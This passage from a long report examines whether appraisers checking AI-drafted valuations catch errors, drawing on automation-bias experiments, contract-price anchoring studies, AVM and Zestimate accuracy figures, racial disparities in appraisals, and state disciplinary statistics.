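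Appraisers had anchors before AI because they usually know the contract price on a home purchase. Diaz and Hansz cite an analysis of 600,000 mortgages that Fannie Mae bought in 1993, in which 95% of the appraised values were at or above the sale price. That figure overstates the pattern because the data exclude sales that collapsed after a low appraisal. Still, the fair comparison for an appraiser with an AI tool is an appraiser who already knows the contract price.

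### Experts with AI advice that is sometimes wrong

The best experiments on experts who receive AI advice come from medicine, because researchers there can often establish the right answer. Comparable trials with appraisers, lawyers or auditors are hard to find.

Radiologists reading mammograms were much less accurate when advice attributed to an AI was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 images, each with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the advice was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The AI was fictitious, and its error rate was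 higher than a clinical tool's should be.

Language models can mislead doctors too. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and the option of consulting ChatGPT's recommendations. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. Half were offered the original recommendations, and the other half were offered versions with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The doctors offered error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about 28 points.

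The course evidently wasn't enough, but the researchers had no untrained group, so we can't tell how much it helped. They also had no group working without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another experiment that did make that comparison, with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to be right, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were on their own.

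Experts can follow a tool's mistakes and still do better with it. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers' accuracy rose from 68.9% to 90.0% with AI, where guessing would score 50%. The AI was wrong in 12% of cases. Readers followed it in 70% of the cases where it missed a problem and 76% of those where it raised a false alarm, so about 8% or 9% of readings contained the AI's mistake. Agreement between readers also rose, from 26% to 72%.

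Appraisal reports written with AI could be more accurate on average while the appraiser's signature became weaker evidence that anyone had tested the figures. If two appraisers used the same tool, their agreement on a value would also provide less confirmation than it used to.

### Experts who don't give way

Other experiments had results more favorable to signers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI's estimate, a task closer to valuing a house than a yes-or-no diagnosis is. In 560 assessments, the experts' estimates moved from one side of the researchers' 25% threshold to the other only 67 times. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. The researchers therefore put automation bias at about 7% of all assessments. Since these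 include cases where the AI was right, the experts must have accepted a larger share of its wrong advice.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets and members of the public made identifications with an AI's help, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors examining the esophagus disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. An appraiser who rejects a sound adjustment because software suggested it hasn't checked the model's work either.

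People may be more skeptical of a machine than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either an AI or another person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports 86 instances in which most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI, and they were right in 76. That count leaves out the AI's errors that most of them accepted.

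Some of the evidence for automation bias also comes from people with little stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks that did not affect them, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on work similar to their own. The studies that did find bias under those conditions found much weaker effects. The mammogram experiment is an exception to this pattern, since its participants were radiologists doing their usual kind of work.

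*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written in working clinics by doctors with and without a chatbot's help, and the researchers could not reliably tell the two sets apart. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it gives little evidence about whether the doctors would have caught an error, because nobody had planted any.

The trials rule out the assumption that a qualified person will usually notice an error in the work they are shown, but they don't support a single rate at which experts accept wrong advice.

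### What makes people check

Warnings and rewards for accuracy do little to reduce anchoring, according to Simply Psychology. People do better when they have to think of reasons why the anchor might be wrong. Chapman and Johnson reduced anchoring by asking participants how an item differed from the anchor, but asking about similarities had no effect, presumably because participants were already thinking of those. An appraiser could likewise write down three reasons why a tool's $35,000 garage adjustment might be too high before deciding whether to use it.

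It may also matter whether signers make their own judgment before seeing the AI's. The tissue experts and the West Point cadets gave their own answers first, and relatively few then switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong. The readers of mammograms and ultrasound images saw the AI's answer as they worked, and they followed many of its errors. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that the order made the difference, but an appraiser could easily pick her own comparable sales before opening the tool. The cadets also rejected good advice, however, which suggests that she might then keep a poor first choice.

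Vendors could help by changing what the tool displays. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Another approach is selective prediction, in which the tool gives no answer when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that this limited the harm from giving clinicians wrong advice, but that the clinicians then missed more true cases. An appraiser might similarly take the lack of an answer about a house's condition to mean that nothing is wrong with it.

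The signature might be the best remedy for automation bias, if people check more carefully when they have to answer for the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accountability among the factors that seem to affect how strong the bias is. Experiments with simulated cases may overstate how readily a licensed appraiser would defer to a model, because participants couldn't lose a license over a wrong answer.

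But appraisers have a financial incentive to skip checking. Suppose a report's text takes two hours to research and write, and software cuts that to 24 minutes, the 80% saving one vendor advertises. If the draft makes 20 claims about the property and the market, and each takes three minutes to verify, full checking takes an hour. An appraiser who checks every claim then saves 36 minutes, while one who checks none saves 96 for the same fee. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer more as checking gets harder, and not all 20 claims will be easy to check.

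### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person who takes the blame in such a system a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can likewise absorb the blame when an automated system fails, protecting the system and the company behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened. An appraiser is in that position if her client insists on a particular tool, she signs the appraisal, and the tool is wrong.

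In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, surveyed 40 of these policies and identified two flaws. People are mostly unable to oversee algorithms in the ways the policies require. And because a human reviewer seems to take care of an algorithm's faults, the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms and for agencies and vendors to escape blame. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it. In a comment reported in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025), Green says reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through.

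Under Green's test, appraisal regulators would need evidence that appraisers who follow Advisory Opinion 41 catch errors. The Appraisal Standards Board based its argument on who owes duties under USPAP. That is a sound way to decide whom to discipline, but a lender can't learn from it how many errors get through.

Defenders of the signer can reasonably reply to Green that an appraiser is more than an overseer. Green's typical reviewer approves or rejects an algorithm's recommendation, but an appraiser can visit the house, find her own comparable sales and finish the job without the tool. This reply weakens as tools do more of the work. An appraiser who receives a complete draft with a value, comparable sales and text is close to being a reviewer.

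A lender that gives up on appraisers because they miss some errors will probably rely on a model that nobody checks house by house. An appraiser's imperfect check may still be worth having, provided the lender doesn't mistake it for a perfect one and cut back on its own tests.

On Elish's concern about unfair blame, an appraiser doesn't in principle violate USPAP merely because a value turned out wrong, and one who used reasonable care should be able to show it from the workfile. With a state board as quiet as Nebraska's, the public might worry less about unfair blame than about nobody being blamed at all.

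### Errors an appraiser can find and errors she can't

Whether the signer view is fair depends on the kind of error.

| Possible error | Can the appraiser find it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| The tool invented a sale | Yes | Look it up in the listing service or public record |
| The floor area of the appraised house is wrong | Yes | Measure it |
| The house has a visible defect that no database records | Yes, if she visits | Inspect it |
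| The garage adjustment is too high | Usually | Compare pairs of sales or rerun the regression |
| The tool left out a better comparable sale | Partly | Run her own search |
| A comparable sale's basement is wrongly listed as living space | Partly | Study photographs and old listings |
| The tool values every house in the county 3% too high | Hardly ever | Compare many values with later sale prices |
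| The training data undervalue some neighborhoods | No | Examine the data or test the model across neighborhoods |

The seventh row is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the tool's errors have a standard deviation of 10%, so that a single value tells her almost nothing about a 3% bias. To have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical test, she would need about

n = (2.8 × 10% / 3%)² ≈ 87

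houses whose sale prices she later learns. Many of her jobs may be refinances, which produce no sale price, and the vendor may update the tool before she gets to 87. A large lender could run the same test on last month's loans.

The four requirements in the March draft of Advisory Opinion 41 address the errors in the upper part of the table. The appraiser can meet the first three, which concern the tool's purpose, limits and workings, largely by reading what the vendor publishes, and doing so may stop her from using a suburban tool on a ranch. She can catch an invented sale only through the fourth, evaluating the output, and the experiments are directly relevant to whether she will do that well. None of the four requires her to find the errors in the last two rows. This is realistic because she couldn't find them, but the AVM rule doesn't require lenders to find them either.

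### A trial with appraisers

A randomized trial could measure how well appraisers catch the errors in the upper rows. Researchers would hire licensed appraisers to value houses that had just sold, before the prices became public, and would not tell them the contract price. One group would work without AI. A second would see an AI tool's value, comparable sales and draft text from the start, and a third would see them only after recording their own value. The researchers would plant an error in some of the files, such as a sale that never happened or a $35,000 garage adjustment where the sales support $20,000. Half of the appraisers in each group would know that a reviewer would question them about the report, with part of their fee at stake.

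The researchers would count the planted errors left in signed reports, and measure how far each value was from the sale price and how long the work took. If appraisers who expected questions caught nearly all the errors, lenders would be right to rely on the signature as much as they do. If they caught half, and no more than the appraisers who expected no questions, threatening their licenses would be unlikely to help them catch more, and lenders would need to test the tools themselves. If the third group did much better than the second, state boards could require appraisers to record a value before opening the tool.

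The trial would be expensive. To distinguish a group that catches 50% of errors from one that catches 65%, the researchers would need about 170 planted errors in each group, and more if some appraisers catch nearly everything and others nearly nothing. Errors would also have to be rare, because appraisers who saw one in every second file would become suspicious. At one error in ten files, each group would have to complete 1,700 appraisals, which at $500 each would cost $850,000 per group. Planting an error in every fourth file would cut that to $340,000, but the appraisers would probably be more alert than they are at work.

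## Whether model values are more accurate or fairer than appraisers' values

One reason to pay for an appraiser is to catch a tool's mistakes. Another is that the appraiser's own opinion of value might be more accurate than a model's, or fairer to the owner. Researchers have compared the two on millions of loans. Most of the disagreement over the results arises because an appraiser who values a house for a buyer's lender knows the price in the sales contract, which a model usually isn't given.

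### Two measures of accuracy

The absolute percentage error of an estimate is how far it falls above or below the sale price, as a percentage of that price. The median absolute percentage error is the middle value when the errors are ranked by size. Lenders also look at the share of estimates within 10% of the sale price. Suppose a model and an appraiser who has read the sales contracts both value five houses.

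| Sale price | Model's value | Model's error | Appraiser's value | Appraiser's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $412,000 | +3% | $400,000 | 0% |
| $250,000 | $235,000 | −6% | $250,000 | 0% |
| $500,000 | $540,000 | +8% | $505,000 | +1% |
| $300,000 | $264,000 | −12% | $303,000 | +1% |
| $200,000 | $250,000 | +25% | $204,000 | +2% |

The model's errors, in order of size, are 3%, 6%, 8%, 12% and 25%, so its median error is 8%, and three of its five values (60%) fall within 10% of the price. The appraiser's median error is 1%, and all five of her values fall within 10%. She looks eight times as accurate by median error, but she already knew the prices. Neither measure reflects the size of the worst errors. If the model had valued the last house at $400,000, twice its price, its scores would be the same.

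A sale price is an imperfect test of an estimate, even one made without knowing the price. It is what one buyer paid on one day, and another buyer might have paid 3% more. The seller may also have agreed to cover some of the buyer's costs, which makes the contract price higher than what the seller effectively received. Jackson (2024), in *Mind the Appraisal Gap*, subtracts these concessions before comparing prices with appraisals. When a low appraisal causes a sale to fall through, the records may show no price.

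A refinanced house has no new sale price, so researchers usually compare the refinance appraisal with a model's value. This comparison shows how far apart the two are but not which is more accurate.

### What appraisers do with the contract price

The 1993 figure that Diaz and Hansz cite, with 95% of appraisals at or above the sale price, left out sales that fell through. *The Influence of Contract Prices and Relationships on Collateral Valuation*, by Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, avoids that problem by using 6.5 million appraisals for home purchases from 2013 to 2017, including those for loans that never closed. Three of the four researchers worked for Fannie Mae, which supplied the data. Appraisers valued 92.1% of the homes at or above the contract price, and 29.4% at exactly that price. Fannie Mae's own AVM valued 46.3% of the same homes below the contract price, close to the half expected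 from an estimate that ignores the contract price.

The appraisers were far more accurate by the usual measure, with about 89% of their values within 5% of the contract price, compared with 41% of the model's. But their average value was only 0.4% higher than the model's, so the main difference was that their values clustered more tightly around the contract price, which they already knew.

The researchers followed the appraisals step by step to see where the clustering came from. The raw prices of the comparable sales that appraisers chose averaged at least the contract price for 70% of homes. Adjusting for differences such as floor area raised this share to 75%. The share rose to 92% at the last step, where the appraiser decides how much weight to give each sale.

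Suppose the contract price is $500,000 and three comparable sales have adjusted prices of $480,000, $495,000 and $510,000. Their plain average is $495,000, which falls short of the contract price. If the appraiser puts 56% of the weight on the highest sale and splits the rest equally, the weighted average is about $500,000. Appraisers used unequal weights to reach the contract price in 69% of the cases where a plain average would have fallen short. An appraiser may have good reasons to give one sale more weight, such as its being closer or more similar, but the pattern barely changed when the researchers allowed for those reasons.

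A price negotiated between a willing buyer and seller is evidence of value, which gives an appraiser reason to move her estimate toward that price but not all the way to it. If her own research suggests $480,000, the contract price is $500,000, and she gives the contract four times as much weight as her research, she should arrive at $496,000. In most cases where appraisers' initial estimates were below the contract price, they went all the way up to it.

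The pattern was strongest when appraisers worked with the lenders, loan officers and real estate brokers they dealt with most often. Using an appraisal management company partly reduced it. An appraiser certifies that her pay doesn't depend on reaching a particular value. This can be true of each job, but she still has reasons to favor the contract price, because a low figure could lose her future work or bring complaints that take unpaid hours to answer.

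*Attribute misreporting and appraisal bias* examines cases where the same appraiser described the same comparable sale in more than one report. Some appraisers appeared to understate the comparable's features when the contract price of the house they were valuing was higher than a model's estimate. Understating those features helps justify a higher value for the house. Among borrowers with small down payments, those whose appraisals had inconsistent descriptions were 9.8% more likely to fall seriously behind on the loan.

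### When the appraiser doesn't know the price

In *Contract Price Confirmation Bias*, Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2016) studied 8,533 foreclosed Fannie Mae houses that two appraisers had valued within six months of each other, with no repairs or alterations in between. Fannie Mae hired the first appraiser to help it market the house, before there was a sale contract. The buyer's lender ordered the second appraisal after the parties had agreed on a price.

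| | Price unknown | Price known |
|---|---|---|
| Value exactly equal to the contract price | 3.0% | 19.2% |
| Value within 10% of the contract price | 60.6% | 84.3% |

The first appraisers' values fell below the eventual price somewhat more often than above it. The second appraisers' values were at or above it 92.7% of the time, and were 4.2% higher on average after the researchers allowed for rising local prices. In the published version, Eriksen and colleagues give a range of 4.2% to 8.3%.

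About six in ten independent appraisals came within 10% of the price. This share may understate appraisers' usual accuracy, because foreclosed houses are often run-down and hard to compare with their neighbors. It may also overstate their accuracy, because Fannie Mae had the first appraisal while marketing the house, and that appraisal could have influenced the price.

An appraisal that repeats the contract price gives a lender little information about risk. In *Appraising Home Purchase Appraisals*, a Philadelphia Federal Reserve working paper, Calem, Kenney and colleagues (2018) concluded that appraisals appeared less useful than AVMs for measuring default risk. According to the journal version, published under the same title in 2021, borrowers whose appraisal equaled the contract price were more likely to default.

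However, the minority of appraisals that fall below the contract price can help the buyer. In Fannie Mae's *Housing Market Effects of Appraising Below Contract* (2016), a low appraisal raised the buyer's chance of renegotiating a lower price from 8% to 51%, and the chance of a delayed or canceled sale from 25% to 32%.

### How close the models come

Zillow publishes separate Zestimate error figures for homes that are for sale and homes that aren't. These are the national figures from July 2025.

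| | On the market | Off the market |
|---|---|---|
| Median error | 1.83% | 7.01% |
| Within 5% of sale price | 83.95% | 38.69% |
| Within 10% | 95.39% | 62.71% |
| Within 20% | 98.83% | 83.20% |

The figures have hardly changed since. Firks, in *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?*, an estate agent's guide for sellers, gives Zillow's August 2026 medians as 1.78% and 7.20%.

The columns differ so much for the same reason that appraisers appear accurate. Once a home is for sale, the model can use the listing, including the asking price, and most homes sell for close to the asking price. The off-market figure is the better guide for refinancing, where there is no listing.

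For homes not listed for sale, about 63% of Zillow's estimates fell within 10% of the sale price, compared with about 61% of appraisals by appraisers who hadn't seen the sale contract. The two figures come from different houses and different years, and Zillow leaves foreclosure sales out of its model, so they don't show that the model is more accurate. But they give little support to the idea that licensed appraisers who visit a house get much closer to the price, on average, than a model does without a visit.

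About 17% of the off-market estimates missed by more than 20%, so large errors are more common than one would expect from the median. The same was true of the figures Zillow reported at the time of the Illinois case. Accuracy also varies by place. The median off-market error was 4.27% in Las Vegas, which has many similar houses, but 11.37% in Pittsburgh and 12.03% in Vermont, where only 44% of estimates came within 10%.

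Bogin and Shui of the FHFA concluded that automated values might be more accurate than appraisals, especially in rural areas, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *FHFA Working Paper Touts Benefit Of Automated Valuation Models* (2018). They found that more than a quarter of rural appraisals exceeded the contract price by over 5%. An appraiser with few comparable sales has more freedom to choose a high one. This weakens the argument of the appraisers' groups that used farms as their best example, although a model that values rural houses tolerably well may still be useless for a farm with water rights.

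All these figures depend on whether the tester gives the model information it wouldn't have when a lender uses it. The vendor Veros argued in June 2025 that some common testing methods have built-in biases, and proposed one closer to how mortgage lenders work. A lender comparing two vendors' error rates should ask whether either model was given the asking price during testing.

### Language models as valuers

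Sellers already ask chatbots what their houses are worth. *How Brokers Are Pivoting Pricing Conversations Amid Rise in AI-Driven Valuations* (McGuire, 2026) describes the friction this causes when the agent suggests a different listing price.

*On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal* (2025) asked language models for house prices directly. With good prompts, the models came close to conventional machine-learning models but didn't beat them. Their main fault was overconfidence, as they gave price ranges that were too narrow. A lender can allow for a wide range by lending less, but a range that is too narrow hides the risk. Zhu and Han (2025), in *REAL*, tested models on 5,316 questions about housing transactions for the Chinese property company Beike and found much room for improvement. Both tests used models that are now well behind the best, and newer ones would probably do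 better. Even a much better model would need access to recent local sales, which appraisers get from their listing service.

Other researchers have used language models to extract information about houses and ordinary statistics to estimate prices. In *GenZ* (2025), a model turned listing photographs into written descriptions, and a statistical formula estimated prices from features in those descriptions. Its median error without the listing price was about 12%, worse than Zillow's 7% for off-market homes. In *LLM-Enhanced Multimodal House Price Prediction using Structured, Textual, and Visual Features* (November 2026), a language model picked out details from text, another model sorted the photographs, and a conventional machine-learning program set the price. The system's average error was about 30% lower than that of a deep-learning model tested in the same study.

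Testers can compare the values from a combined system like this with sale prices, but the language model can introduce a new kind of error. If it reads "kitchen ready for your updates" as "updated kitchen", the pricing program will value the house as if the kitchen had been updated.

### Low appraisals in Black and Hispanic neighborhoods

A median error does not show whose homes are misvalued. Freddie Mac's researchers reported in 2021 that appraisals for home purchases between 2015 and 2020 were below the contract price more often in Black and Latino neighborhoods than in mostly white ones. In 2022 they reported that the difference remained after they accounted for other relevant factors.

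Jackson, an economist at the OCC who summarizes both studies, found the same pattern in purchase appraisals from mid-2018 to the end of 2020. About 9% of all appraisals were low, and the rate in majority-minority neighborhoods was 65% higher than in majority-white ones. Minority buyers in those neighborhoods were nearly twice as likely as white buyers there to get a low appraisal. Elsewhere, Black and Hispanic buyers were less likely than white buyers of similar homes to get one. Jackson doesn't treat the gaps as proof of discrimination, since appraisers, whose offices are mostly in white areas, may know the other neighborhoods less well.

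Grodzicki, Cannon and colleagues (2024), in *Home Purchase Appraisals in Minority Neighborhoods*, tested that explanation at the FHFA, where they could follow individual appraisers from place to place. Before any adjustment, low appraisals were 66% more common in a neighborhood where half the residents were African American than in one with none. Comparing similar houses, neighborhoods and appraisers cut the gap to 23%. Another method, which used where African Americans lived in 1970 to exclude recent neighborhood changes, put it at about 13%. The gap largely disappeared when the appraiser had worked in that neighborhood before, but general experience made no difference. If unfamiliarity is the cause, lenders could reduce the problem by choosing appraisers who know the area.

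The rate of low appraisals also moves with the market. Appraisers rely on past sales, so their values lag when prices rise quickly. National Mortgage Professional reports that the rate was 15% in 2021 and 12% in 2022 and returned to normal in early 2023. The Dallas Examiner describes research by Carr and Zonta in which the rate in the Black communities with the most Black borrowers fell from 14.8% to 10.3%. Some of that improvement may be due to the cooler market rather than fairer appraisers.

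### Comparing refinance appraisals with a model

In a refinance, the appraiser usually meets the owner, and no contract price limits the appraiser's discretion. *Appraising the Appraisal* (Williamson and Palim, 2022) compared 1.8 million refinance appraisals from 2019 and 2020 with values from two of Fannie Mae's models. The table gives the median difference between the appraisal and each model's value.

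| Owner and neighborhood | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Black owner, majority-Black area | −0.25% | −0.63% |
| Black owner, majority-white area | −0.58% | −0.39% |
| White owner, majority-white area | +0.42% | +0.65% |
| White owner, majority-Black area | +1.84% | +0.63% |

These differences are small, about $600 to $4,000 per house. The gap was larger for high appraisals. In majority-Black areas, 23% of white-owned homes had an appraisal at least 10% above the first model's value, against 13% of Black-owned homes. In majority-white areas, the figures were 16% and 10%. Appraisals at least 10% below the model's value were about equally common for both groups. On this evidence, white owners more often received generous appraisals, which can mean a cheaper or larger loan.

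Williamson and Palim call the results indicative of possible bias but not conclusive. Where newcomers are renovating houses and pushing up prices, an appraiser who sees the renovations may be right and the model's value out of date. The results also depend on the choice of model, since the largest difference in the table shrinks by two-thirds under the second one.

*Do Appraiser and Borrower Race Affect Mortgage Collateral Valuation?*, by Ambrose, Conklin and colleagues, found larger gaps in older loans. It covered more than 220,000 refinances by New Century, a subprime lender that went bankrupt in 2007. Relative to an AVM, and after an adjustment for features the model might miss, appraisers valued minority-owned homes 1.8 to 4.2 percentage points lower than white-owned ones. The gap for Black owners was about the same whether the appraiser was Black or white, so hiring more Black appraisers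 might not remove it. The lender and the period were both unusual, and according to the website AI Home Building, a 2025 version by the same researchers found a gap of under 0.4%, too small to distinguish from zero. That account is secondhand, but it is a reason not to rely on the 4.2-point estimate.

A related dispute is about home prices. Brookings researchers estimated that homes in Black neighborhoods were worth 23% less than similar homes elsewhere. Critics at the American Enterprise Institute cut this to 16% by comparing neighborhoods with similar incomes, and to 9% by changing their other controls. The Brookings researchers replied that the comparison had dropped poor Black neighborhoods and rich white ones. A witness told the House Financial Services Committee (2022) that federal proposals on appraiser bias ignored socioeconomic differences and could cause millions of homes to be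 misvalued. Much of the disagreement is over whether income is a separate explanation for low prices or one of the ways past discrimination still lowers them.

### How a model can be accurate and still unfair

A model gives a house the same value whoever owns it, and no conversation with the owner can influence the figure. This removes the individual appraiser's discretion, but the value still depends on the prices used to train the model.

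Suppose two identical houses stand on either side of a boundary. On one side, lenders refused mortgages for decades, and similar houses now sell for $300,000. On the other, they sell for $375,000. Even if a model predicts both prices perfectly, an owner on the first side can borrow only $240,000 at 80% of value, while an owner on the second can borrow $300,000. If the first owner can't afford a new roof as a result, the house will sell for less next time, and that lower price will enter the training data. Tech Policy Press likewise argues that even a perfectly accurate AVM would carry today's discrimination into future values. An honest appraiser has the same problem, because appraisers also estimate what buyers will pay. Correcting the prices themselves would take other policies, such as easier renovation loans.

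Models can also be less accurate in Black neighborhoods. *To Err Is Automated* (Neal, Perry and Zhu) compared AVM values with 2018 sales in Atlanta. The error was 31.1% of the sale price in majority-Black neighborhoods and 12.5% in majority-white ones. It was 43.1% in majority-Black areas that the federal Home Owners' Loan Corporation had once redlined, or marked as risky for lending. *Why Automated Home Valuation Technology Errors Disproportionately Affect Majority-Black Neighborhoods* (Neal, Zhu and Young, 2021), a summary of the Urban Institute's earlier work, attributes the difference to lower sale prices. A $20,000 error is 5% of a $400,000 house but 20% of a $100,000 one. The larger percentage error can still harm the owner of the cheaper house, because the amount they can borrow is a percentage of the home's value.

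Veros disputes the finding. It tested its own model and found that the median error barely varied with the racial makeup of an area, according to National Mortgage News' *Two reports present very different pictures of appraisal bias*. Veros has an obvious interest in the answer. Both results could be right, since the researchers tested models other than Veros's, and a median ignores the size of the largest errors. Outsiders would need to run several vendors' models on the same sales to settle the question.

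Tech Policy Press also argues that AVMs overvalue homes in communities of color as often as they undervalue them, which roughly halves the harm from low values. This doesn't help owners whose homes are undervalued, but a regulator should therefore look at the direction of errors as well as their size.

### One error in a thousand houses

Human errors vary from one appraiser to the next. The two appraisers of each foreclosed house agreed on its condition only 56% of the time, and in 59% of cases their measurements of its living area differed by more than 1%. A lender with many loans can tolerate this, because high and low values partly cancel out. With 1,000 loans on $500,000 houses and independent errors with a standard deviation of 10%, the average error is typically about 0.3%, or $1,600 a house. If a single model values all 1,000 houses 3% too high, the average error is $15,000 a house,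 and adding more loans won't reduce it.

Appraisers' errors aren't independent either, which weakens this argument for them. Appraisers who knew the contract price gave values 4.2% higher than those who didn't. On a $500,000 house that is $21,000, a larger shared error than the one in the example. This error has also been hard to correct. Reforms in 2009 and 2010 barred lenders from influencing appraisers, and the share of appraisals at or above the purchase price on loans for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac fell from 98% in 2007 to 94% in 2009, but then began to rise again. A vendor can correct a model's fault more easily, if someone is looking for it.

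Zillow, which had one of the most sophisticated AVMs in the country, relied on its own valuations to buy houses directly from owners and resell them. It closed the business in 2021 after losses that Jackson puts at more than half a billion dollars and attributes to Zillow's inability to predict home values accurately.

A company that uses a model to buy houses also faces an error that the published figures don't measure. Suppose its offers are right on average, their errors have a standard deviation of 10%, and owners know what their houses are worth. Owners accept the offers that are too high and refuse those that are too low. The company then overpays by about 8% on average for the houses it gets, even though its model is unbiased. Lenders face a milder version if borrowers can try several lenders and take the one whose model gives the highest value.

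Zillow made the model, relied on it and bore the loss, so it had strong reason to notice the problem and stop. A lender that sells its loans and uses a vendor whose contract caps the vendor's liability might keep relying on a flawed model for much longer.

### Loans that need an appraiser and loans that don't

The evidence supports doing without an appraiser on some loans. When a buyer makes a large down payment on an ordinary house with many recent sales nearby, the lender already has a negotiated price, and a model that hasn't seen that price provides a more independent check than most appraisers do. The buyer does lose the chance to use a low appraisal to bargain for a lower price. A small refinance is safe because the loan would be less than the house is worth even if the model's value were much too high. If an owner borrows $200,000 against a house that a model values at $500,000, the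 model's value would have to be more than two and a half times the true value before the loan exceeded it.

A cash-out refinance for up to 80% of the house's value is much riskier. The house has no sale price, the owner wants a high figure, and a value 25% too high would make the loan equal to the house's full value. Errors of more than 20% are common for off-market homes. An appraiser alone may not be enough either. Eriksen and colleagues cite research on such loans, which found that appraisers' values often exceeded the researchers' own estimates and that borrowers with overvalued houses defaulted more. For these loans, a lender should probably use both a model and a visit to the house. The same goes for farms, unusual houses, and any house whose condition nobody has recorded.

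The hard cases are in between, such as ordinary houses with small down payments and homes in neighborhoods where models make large percentage errors. Fannie Mae has much of the data needed to decide them. According to the Appraisal Institute (2026), Fannie Mae counts 5.34 million loans since 2018 on which borrowers used an alternative to a traditional appraisal, saving about $550 each, but we can't tell from the savings how the loans performed. Fannie Mae could publish the defaults and losses on these loans beside those on similar loans with appraisals, especially loans that only just qualified for a waiver and loans that only just missed. Even that would be weak evidence about what would happen in a crash, because very few AVMs have been through several financial cycles, as Williamson and Palim note.

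Lenders could also withhold the contract price from appraisers on a random sample of purchases and run several AVMs on the same houses before they sell. If the appraisers were more accurate than the models on houses in poor condition, or in neighborhoods with few sales, the agencies would know where to keep requiring appraisals. Publishing the errors by neighborhood, including whether values were too high or too low, would show whether replacing appraisers in each one would leave owners better or worse off.

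## What follows when a valuation is wrong

Appraisers and models both miss the sale price by a wide margin fairly often. Under each of the three views, some person or company should answer for these errors. Whether they do depends on how state boards and courts treat complaints, and on who has the money to pay.

### What state boards do to appraisers

States reported 791 disciplinary actions against appraisers in 2024 and 755 in 2025, according to the Appraisal Subcommittee's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). About 66,000 people held appraisal credentials at the end of 2025, many of them in more than one state, so there was roughly one action that year for every 87 appraisers.

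The 755 actions in 2025 make it an ordinary year, close to the average of 776 a year in the Subcommittee's table, which covers January 2015 to December 2025. The Subcommittee gives the average over the last ten years as 854, which makes 2025 look unusually quiet, but it seems to have divided the table's total of 8,535 by ten instead of eleven.

Most penalties are light. Boards imposed a fine in about a third of the 8,535 actions and extra education in 30%. They suspended the appraiser's license in 10% and revoked it in 3%, or about 25 revocations a year nationwide. The Maryland Department of Labor's *Disciplinary Actions 2025* lists civil penalties of $250, $500 and $1,000, one with a 15-hour course and another with a reprimand.

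Penalties this small give an appraiser little financial reason to check an AI draft. Suppose she writes 200 reports a year and saves an hour on each by skipping the checks. If carelessness raised her chance of discipline to 10% a year, nearly nine times the average, and discipline meant a $1,000 fine and a 15-hour course, she would save 200 hours a year and lose, on average, $100 and an hour and a half of study. Revocation would end her career, but 3% of disciplinary actions are revocations, so her chance of one would be about one in 300 each year.

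The numbers also vary a great deal by state. Over the eleven years, Oklahoma reported 715 actions, while Texas, a much larger state, reported 524 and Vermont reported none. Nebraska reported 17, although a state with its 656 appraisers would have had about 60 at the national rate. Its first quarter of 2026, with three grievances and no discipline, was therefore typical for the state. Nebraska's appraisers may be better than average, or people there may complain less. Boards also differ in strictness. According to the Nebraska Real Property Appraiser Board, speakers at the regulators' conference in April 2026 presented cases in which jurisdictions had decided the same matters differently.

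A board can discipline an appraiser without finding that anyone lost money. The Subcommittee's policy is that a state shouldn't dismiss an alleged violation only because the public suffered no harm, though the size of a loss may affect the penalty. An appraiser can therefore be disciplined over an empty workfile even if the value was right. Sound records can also spare an appraiser from discipline over a value that was far too high.

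Someone who doesn't know where to complain can call the Subcommittee's national hotline. Its staff referred 315 complaints in 2025, all to state agencies. The hotline covers violations of USPAP and threats to appraisers' independence, so a complaint about a model's valuation doesn't clearly fit when no appraiser took part. A homeowner in that position can write to a federal agency. Individual property owners sent 422 complaints about appraisals to five federal agencies in 2025, 369 of them to the CFPB. The agencies don't report how many concerned a model.

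### What the loan buyers notice

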